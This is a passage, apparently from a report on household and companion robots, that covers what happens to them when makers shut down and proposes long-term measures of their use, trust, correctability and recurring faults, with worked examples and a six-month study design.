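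The family needed a way to correct one mistaken identity. Joan's robot could tell people who it has identified them as and let them reply, "No, I'm Petra." It could then move that day's corrections to Petra's profile and keep the rest of what it has learned. This would also reduce the need to store pictures of every visitor.

### Who keeps the robot working

A robot also needs maintenance to last. To study this, Kamino and colleagues interviewed 13 owners of companion robots in the Tokyo area and spoke to two manufacturers and a repair company. Several owners feared that the manufacturer would stop supporting their robot, and some were stockpiling parts.

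That company, A-FUN, repairs older models of Sony's robot dog, then called AIBO. Sony announced the end of the product line in 2006 and stopped supporting the first generation in 2014, the year A-FUN began its repair service. A repair can cost up to $700 and takes at least two weeks, with no guarantee of success. Because the original parts are no longer made, A-FUN takes them from dogs that other owners have donated. It needs five or six donated dogs to refurbish one. Before taking a donated dog apart, A-FUN arranges a funeral at a Buddhist temple to give the owner a sense of closure.

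Between Sony's announcement and the start of A-FUN's service, many owners threw away dogs that needed repair, though some might still have been repairable. The title of a related study, *A Robot's Life is Over When People Give Up*, fits these dogs. Their owners discarded them after they stopped expecting anyone to fix them, which could have been years before repair became impossible.

A-FUN first asks who uses the dog, how often, and on what kind of floor, so it can also advise on preventing further damage. It takes particular care over scratches, because some owners would be upset to lose marks they consider part of their history with the dog. Anyone repairing Joan's robot should take the same care with its learned behaviour. Restoring the factory settings might fix the fault, but it would also erase months of corrections.

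Owners support one another too. Three friends promised to look after each other's aibo robot dogs if one of them died. Tech Briefs' *People, Not Design Features, Make a Robot Social* describes a couple who chose a robot over a living pet because it carried less emotional risk. They had also planned for its care after their deaths. Muravyov and Cila cite research by Kamino's group in which breakdowns and repairs revealed emotional work that usually goes unnoticed. In the tidying robot's household, Petra probably does most of this emotional work. If she stopped, Joan and Sam might lose the robot even if they still wanted it.

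These interviews can't show how common such devotion is. Kamino and colleagues recruited participants during earlier fieldwork among robot owners, so people who had stopped using their robot after a month were unlikely to take part.

### When the manufacturer ends the service

A company's closure can disable every robot it has sold. Moxie, a companion robot for children, depended on its maker's servers for conversations, reading exercises and daily missions. When the company, Embodied, suddenly shut down, Moxie could do little more than blink without the servers, according to Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die*. Embodied eventually announced OpenMoxie, a community project meant to make the robots usable again. Something similar had already happened to other companion robots. *Anki, Jibo, and Kuri*, a guest post in IEEE Spectrum, describes how the robot maker Anki closed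 abruptly less than a year after two home robots, Jibo and Kuri, came to an end.

Storing a robot's memories on a server can also protect them if the robot's body is destroyed. After an earthquake in Japan in 2024, the head of the company that makes the companion robot LOVOT told owners not to feel guilty about leaving their robots behind, because the company had backups of connected robots' memories. However, memories on a server may be lost if the company fails, whereas a copy stored inside the robot would survive that but be lost with the robot's body. Joan's corrections would be safest if the family had its own backup that another copy of the robot's software could read.

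When asked who should be responsible for keeping Moxie running, participants in *I Don't Want You to Die* (2025) named the company, its software developers and the government. One participant proposed a final software update that would let the robot perform basic functions indefinitely without the company, and several suggested a subscription.

A subscription works only while enough people pay. Suppose a robot's servers cost $50,000 a month and 5,000 families pay $10 each. If half of them leave, the rest have to pay $20 each, which will probably drive more of them away. The last to leave would be the families most attached to the robot or least able to manage without it.

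A final update avoids this problem but could create another. If it keeps the tidying robot running but turns off learning, the robot will follow the family's last set of corrections for as long as it runs. It would still leave Sam's rug alone when he was fifteen. The family might be happy with the robot for a year or two, but they could no longer change it. A final update therefore needs to let the family keep correcting the robot, even if this means dropping a more impressive function such as open-ended conversation.

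Six Degrees of Robotics recommends that manufacturers explain from the start which functions depend on the cloud. It also recommends escrow, in which a third party holds the software and releases it if the company fails. Escrow would protect Joan only if someone else could run the software for her, since she can't read the settings menu or maintain a server. Before buying the robot, Petra could have asked the shop to disconnect it from the internet, then let Joan try to correct it.

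## How to measure sustainability and revisability

Having a user correct a robot once in a shop tests whether it can follow one instruction once. It doesn't test whether the robot will still follow that instruction months later, whether a robot told not to pick up one object will also stop picking up everything else on the table, or whether the user will still want the robot in the house. Each of these needs its own measure, and most take months to assess.

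### What existing evaluations cover

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, separates three kinds of claim. *Mechanism validation* tests one component, such as whether the robot recognises glasses. A *physical task trial* tests the whole robot on a job. *Sustained operation* covers repeated work, recovery from faults and the support the robot needs over time. Most benchmarks last seconds or minutes, so they provide little evidence about sustained operation.

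Gao and colleagues' survey cites the STRANDS project, whose robots worked autonomously for a combined 104 days across four deployments, and another robot that made espresso for 13 hours. But duration alone doesn't show how often somebody had to help, so the survey recommends reporting uptime, exceptions and interventions per operating hour, and keeping first-attempt successes separate from successes after a retry.

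An intervention rate measures how often people had to help, but not whether they had to repeat the same help. A family that corrects twenty different faults once each has the same rate as a family that corrects one fault twenty times.

In *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026) propose evaluating care robots in four stages: simulation, laboratory trials, pilot studies of weeks or months, and long-term deployment. They want researchers to use the same core measures at every stage, including near misses, false alarms per resident per day, caregivers' workload and the time the robot takes to recover from a failure. Researchers could then see which laboratory results also hold in a care home.

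The review's core measures also include how often people mute the robot, pause it or opt out. These actions are useful evidence because someone who mutes a robot has objected without filling in a questionnaire. It also lists minutes of use per day and participation over weeks as signs of acceptability, but these figures show only acceptance, since a person can use a robot every day without good reason.

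*Toward understanding the effects of socially aware robot behavior* (2022) surveyed researchers on which characteristics and metrics would make a good general benchmark of whether a robot conforms to social norms. A general benchmark would make robots easier to compare, but a robot could do well on it while following a rule that its household has dropped. A benchmark based on this survey would also reflect the views of researchers, who don't have to live with the robot. A benchmark for homes would need to score each robot against the rules its household currently wants it to follow.

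### Measuring sustainability

*Continued use* is the number of people who still use the robot in a given week, divided by the number who started. The robot's logs can supply most of this data, but researchers need to count people rather than households, because a household counts as a user as long as one member still uses the robot. Operating hours are a poor measure of use when a robot tidies without being asked. It is more informative to count how often each person requests something, pauses the robot or shuts a door to keep it out.

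To measure *acceptance over time*, researchers should ask the same people the same question in every round and include dropouts in the total. Suppose 20 people start a study. In week 12, twelve say they would keep the robot, three say they wouldn't, and five have dropped out without giving a reason. The acceptance rate is 80% among those who answered, but among all 20 it could be between 60% and 85%, depending on what the missing five think. Phoning those five would narrow the range more than giving the other fifteen a longer questionnaire.

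No questionnaire can directly measure whether people have good reason to accept the robot, but researchers can tell them what the robot records, what its makers trained it to achieve and how often it fails at what they care about, then ask again whether they would keep it. If acceptance drops, some of it depended on people not knowing these facts. Petra's answer might change once she learned why the robot kept praising the clear room. To detect adapted preferences, researchers should also record what people did before the robot arrived, such as how many afternoons a week Joan read.

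The *gap between trust and reliability* is the success rate a person predicts for a task minus the rate the robot achieves. Researchers can get the prediction by asking the person, "Of the next ten times, how often will it get this right?" In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026), care providers teach a pair of robot arms over three visits to a research home, and the researchers compare predicted with actual performance.

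Researchers should calculate the gap separately for each task, because overtrust in one task can cancel out undertrust in another. Suppose Petra expects the robot to handle glasses correctly 90% of the time and carry cups safely 50% of the time, but the actual rates are 50% for glasses and 90% for cups. Her average gap is zero, although she is wrong by 40 percentage points on each task. The measured rate also has to use the household's definition of success, so a pair of glasses in the drawer counts as a failure.

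### Measuring revisability

Five measures cover the conditions in the definition of revisable behaviour:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a successful correction | Time from the first attempt until the robot starts getting the situation right reliably | Leaving out faults that nobody managed to correct |
| Correction burden | Minutes each person spends per week, and interventions per operating hour | Ignoring failed attempts and bad timing |
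| Recurrence | Corrected faults that come back ÷ corrected faults that had a chance to | Different numbers of chances |
| Unintended changes | Behaviours that a correction breaks ÷ behaviours that were right before it | Subtracting new faults from fixed ones |
| Influence left after an undo | How often the robot still shows the removed habit, minus how often it would have shown it anyway | Having no robot to compare it with |

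**Time to a successful correction.** A single good response doesn't show that a correction has worked. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) reports both *pass@k*, the share of tasks that a system solves in at least one of k separate runs, and *pass^k*, the share it solves in all of them. If the robot leaves Joan's glasses alone 90% of the time, it will almost certainly do so at least once in five days, but it has only a 59% chance (0.9^5) of doing so on all five.

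Kansal and colleagues tested software agents, not robots. Their method saves the lesson from each mistake in a small add-on network. On one set of office-style tasks, it raised the average success rate in a single run from 64.4% to 73.3%, and the rate of success in all three runs from 51.6% to 64.6%. The rate for all three runs was 80% of the single-run rate without the method and 88% with it, so the agents also became somewhat more consistent.

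Results should include faults that people never manage to correct. Suppose a family corrects four faults in 1, 1, 2 and 3 days, but is still trying to correct how the robot handles the glasses after 84 days. The average for the four corrected faults is under two days, which makes the robot look easy to correct. It would be more accurate to report that the median for all five was two days and that one fault in five remained uncorrected. Researchers should keep counting the days a fault remains uncorrected even after the family stops trying to correct it.

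**Correction burden.** The burden of correcting a robot depends on when the correction happens as well as how long it takes. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) cites an experiment in which interrupting people in the middle of a computer task led to more errors, discomfort and anxiety than interrupting them at a natural break. Three questions from a robot while Wim is lifting Joan could therefore be a greater burden than ten at breakfast. Researchers should record what people were doing at the time and report the burden for each person, since an average could hide that Joan spent an hour on corrections and Petra spent none.

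A low teaching burden is good only if the robot still learns, because a robot that never asked or learned anything would have the lowest burden. In *EgoAsk* (2026), people taught a system about household objects during one tidying session in a simulated home. The study measured how burdensome people found the teaching, but not how accurate or complete the resulting knowledge was. The paper acknowledges that both matter, and that one session can't show how the burden changes as people get used to the system and their routines change.

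**Recurrence.** Before counting a fault as recurring, researchers need to check that the correction still applies. If Sam told the robot to leave his rug alone but later asks it to clear the rug again, the robot isn't repeating a fault when it does so. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) gives an industrial example. When a robot gets a new tool, the assembly order it has learned still applies, but what it has learned about how parts respond to force may not.

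**Unintended changes.** Researchers can give the robot the same fifty unrelated tasks before and after a correction, and count new faults separately from fixed ones. A net accuracy figure can hide real corrections, as *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) shows. When AI models reviewed their own answers, they corrected some errors but made new ones, such as changing a correct "back" to "left" when judging which side of a girl faced a car.

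A robot's behaviour varies even without a correction, so researchers should first repeat the tasks with nothing changed. If one result in fifty changes between those runs and four in fifty get worse after a correction, the correction probably caused about three of the four. Researchers should also vary the positions of the objects between tests, as *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* did.

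**Influence left after an undo.** To calculate the share of a removed person's influence that is left, Pathak and Krishna need a robot that never met that person, which no household has. They also use a simpler measure, *preference match*, the share of 100 test episodes in which the robot does what that person preferred. A study with many homes could use preference match by adding a temporary teacher. In a random half of the homes, a research assistant would teach the robot a harmless habit, such as approaching the table from the left, and then ask for her influence to be removed. If those robots still approach from the left in 62% of tests, compared with 50% in the other homes, the remaining influence is 12 percentage points.

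Behavioural tests can miss errors left in a robot's memory. In *CarryOn* (2026), researchers moved objects while a robot's memory still held their old locations. They counted a correction as valid only if the robot stored the new location and deleted the old one. With text requests, the robot made valid corrections in 76 of 88 trials but handled the follow-up request correctly in 83, so in at least seven trials it acted correctly even though its memory was still wrong. A study of undoing should check the robot's stored records as well as its behaviour.

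### Two robots after twelve weeks

An invented example shows how these measures can change a comparison. Two robots spend twelve weeks in similar households, and each has 60 objects to put away every evening, or 5,040 in all:

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 95% | 90% |
| Faults that people corrected | 40 | 40 |
| Corrected faults that recurred | 18 (45%) | 4 (10%) |

Robot A is clearly better at completing tasks, with 252 failures against robot B's 504. But 18 faults that A's family thought they had corrected have returned, and the family may conclude that correcting it isn't worth the effort. Corrections to B usually last, so if people can correct most of its remaining faults, B could fail less often than A within a few months.

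The success rate may even penalise B for obeying its family. Suppose each family has asked its robot to leave three objects alone every evening, which makes 252 cases over the twelve weeks. B obeys, so the manufacturer counts 252 failures. Excluding these cases would raise B's success rate to 94.7%. If A puts the objects away every time, the manufacturer counts 252 successes that A's family would call failures. Counting them as failures would lower A's rate to 90%.

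The whole difference in recurrence could also arise because A's family happened to correct faults that come up more often. A fault that can occur every day has more opportunities to recur than one that can occur once a fortnight. Suppose both robots repeat a corrected fault on 2% of occasions. The chance that it has recurred at least once is 45% after 30 occasions (1 - 0.98^30) and 10% after five. Researchers should therefore report recurrences per occasion as well as per fault.

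B might also apply its corrections too broadly. If Joan asks it to leave her glasses alone and it stops touching anything on the table, the fault will never recur, but the table will stay untidy. A test of unintended changes would reveal this. It also matters which faults came back, because most families would mind eighteen socks in the wrong basket less than four boxes of medicine in the wrong cupboard. Neither column includes faults that people noticed but didn't correct.

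Gao and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals for success rates near 0 or 100%, and the same method works for recurrence. The 95% intervals are 31% to 60% for A and 4% to 23% for B. They don't overlap, which makes chance a less likely explanation if the faults are independent. But faults in one home involve the same rooms and people, so they may not be independent. With only one home per robot, the study also can't show whether faults recur because the robot forgets or because the family gives confusing instructions.

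### When people stop correcting

The number of corrections a robot receives is the number of faults it makes multiplied by the share that people correct. Suppose a family corrects its robot 12 times in week 2 and twice in week 10. If the robot made 20 faults in week 2, the family corrected 60% of them. The two corrections in week 10 could mean that the robot now makes three or four faults and the family still corrects 60%. They could equally mean that it still makes 20 and the family corrects 10%, or that the family barely used the robot that week.

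Researchers can distinguish these cases by combining usage records, deliberate minor faults and interviews:

| Why corrections fell | Usage records | Planted minor faults | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | People keep making requests | They correct most of the faults they notice | "There's not much left to fix" |
| Resignation | The robot keeps running, but people may work around it | They notice the faults and leave them | "It never listens anyway" |
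| Departure | Requests stop, or the robot stays off | Nobody is there to notice them | "We went back to doing it ourselves" |

*Planted faults* are small mistakes that researchers program into the robot, such as putting Sam's blue cup on the wrong shelf. Because the researchers know how many they planted, they can measure what share people correct. If a family corrects six out of ten planted faults, and also corrects two real faults in week 10, the robot probably made about three real faults that week. If the family corrects only one out of ten, the estimate rises to about 20. This assumes that people are equally likely to correct planted and real faults. Ten planted faults give a rough estimate, since one correction out of ten is compatible with a true rate from 2% to 40%. Researchers would therefore need to pool results from many homes.

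Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, studied planted faults outside the laboratory, using a coffee robot in a university building. Over about three weeks, the robot randomly made one of four planted mistakes, such as forgetting the cup or the coffee capsule. It made at most one of these per coffee and then corrected it without help. The researchers recorded the percentage of errors people reacted to and how quickly they reacted.

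In one study, people's spontaneous reactions to robot errors were hard to interpret. People laughed during 35% of the errors, but also during 33% of interactions at moments when nothing was going wrong. A home study should therefore count deliberate corrections rather than laughs or frowns. It should also leave each planted fault in place until someone corrects it or the evening ends, because people have little reason to correct a robot that always recovers by itself.

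Planting faults burdens the household, so the faults must be harmless. The robot could put a cup on the wrong shelf, for example, but should not misplace a walking stick. People should agree beforehand that some faults will be deliberate, without knowing which. Each correction should work, or the study will cause people to give up on correcting the robot, which is what researchers are trying to detect. Researchers should also plant the same number of faults in every home and exclude these faults from the robot's success and recurrence rates.

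When someone leaves a fault uncorrected, the researcher still has to find out why. Joan may not have seen the cup, may not care where it is, or may have given up correcting the robot. In an interview that week, the researcher can ask whether she noticed the cup and, if so, why she left it. Someone who doesn't work for the manufacturer should interview each person privately, since Joan may not want to criticise Petra's robot in front of her. A general question about how things are going isn't enough, because a household can be satisfied with some of the robot's behaviour while being resigned to other parts of it.

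### A study over six months

Karotz owners took about two months to get past the novelty, so a twelve-week study would include only about a month of ordinary use. Six months would leave time to change things in the household and see what happens. The robot would keep logs throughout, and researchers would repeat the questions on acceptance and trust every month with the same people. A possible schedule is:

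| Time | Event | What researchers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before delivery | They record routines and expectations | What people did and wanted without the robot |
| Months 1 and 2 | Ordinary use, with the first planted faults at the end | How interest fades, and how readily people correct the robot at first |
| Month 3 | Furniture and familiar objects move | Whether corrections still work in a new layout |
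| Month 4 | The household reverses one of its rules | How hard it is to undo a correction |
| Month 5 | A temporary teacher corrects half of the robots, then asks for removal | How much of one person's influence remains |
| Month 6 | More planted faults, then full information about the robot and final interviews | Whether people have given up, and whether they still accept the robot |

Telling people more about the robot comes last because it could change how they treat it. Half of the homes could reverse their rule in month 3 and move their furniture in month 4, so that researchers can separate the effect of each change from that of the time of year. They should also log unplanned changes, such as a new carer or a software update. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that few datasets document configuration changes, staff handovers or changes in consent, although these strongly affect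 how reliable and acceptable a robot is.

The *comparison robot* should have the same body, starting policy and ways to correct it, and differ only in the feature under test, such as how it stores corrections. Researchers should assign homes to the two robots at random. Giving each home both robots in turn would require half as many homes, but a family that has given up on correcting the first would probably try less with the second. Including a few homes without a robot would help show whether changes such as Joan reading less that spring might have happened anyway.

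By month 6, robots that started out identical will have learned different things. One may move slowly because Joan asked it to, while another moves fast because its owners are impatient, so the same speed can't be correct for both. Researchers can instead score each robot on the share of its household's current instructions that it follows. This still favours robots whose families ask for easy things. To reduce this bias, every household could add the same ten instructions to the ones it already gives its robot. Researchers could also save a copy of each robot's policy every month and test all the copies in the same simulated rooms. These steps would make it easier to compare results across such different sites, but they wouldn't fully solve the problem, which Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues regard as unsolved.

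Differences between homes also affect how many the study needs. If each home provides m faults, and the correlation between the outcomes of two faults in the same home is ρ, then researchers need more faults than they would if all were independent, by a factor of

1 + (m - 1) × ρ

With 40 faults per home and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 4.9, so the 40 faults give about as much information as eight independent ones. To distinguish a recurrence rate of 20% from one of 10% by the usual statistical standards, a study would need about 199 independent faults per robot, which means about 975 actual faults, or 25 homes, for each robot. Few studies of home robots have been that large, so a smaller study should probably aim to detect only big differences, or watch the same few homes very closely.

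### Whether to combine the measures into one score

The study would produce at least eight measures, but a buyer would like a single score. The simplest combined score for the two invented robots gives equal weight to task success and to the share of corrected faults that don't recur. Robot A gets 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 55 = 75, and robot B gets 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 90 = 90. If task success counts for more than 87.5% of the score, A scores higher than B. The ranking therefore depends on the chosen weight, and Gao and colleagues conclude that a single score can't capture such trade-offs.

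A bigger problem arises when manufacturers start designing robots to score well. The score then becomes a fixed objective with the same weakness as the six o'clock count, because manufacturers can sacrifice anything it omits. Suppose A's manufacturer changes its app to reject corrections of the 18 faults that kept coming back. Only 22 corrected faults remain and none of them recurs, so A's score rises from 75 to 97.5, although its family can now correct less than before. Including the share of faults that people fail to correct would close this loophole, but manufacturers would have an incentive to find another.

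There is still a good case for a score that combines the measures. A care home manager choosing between six robots will weigh the measures somehow, even if she never writes the weights down. Without a published score, she may rely on task success because it is the easiest figure to find, and each manufacturer can advertise whichever measure its robot does best on. Publishing the weights at least lets people dispute them.

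Comparing robots on many measures also raises the chance of a false positive. If researchers compare two equally good robots on eight independent measures at the 5% significance level, the chance that at least one measure shows a significant difference is 34% (1 - 0.95^8). They can avoid this by naming one main outcome in advance, which could be a combined score, and reporting the other measures alongside it.

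Minimum standards would avoid some of the problems of an average. A robot might have to keep recurrence below 15% and unintended changes below 5%, so it couldn't make up for forgetting corrections by tidying faster. NormGym's measure of joint success works in a similar way. Buyers could compare the robots that met the standards by whatever matters most to them. Manufacturers might still aim only to pass, and the standards would need revising as people discovered what was missing from them.

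Manufacturers shouldn't train robots to maximise the score, whatever form it takes. Gao and colleagues warn that a learned judge used as a training reward shouldn't also evaluate the finished policy, because training may have exploited the judge's errors. The same applies to a published score, so evaluators should keep some of their test faults secret and replace them regularly. The people who live with the robots should help set the standards, since they won't all choose the same ones. Petra might accept ten minutes of corrections a week, while Joan might insist that none of them require the app.
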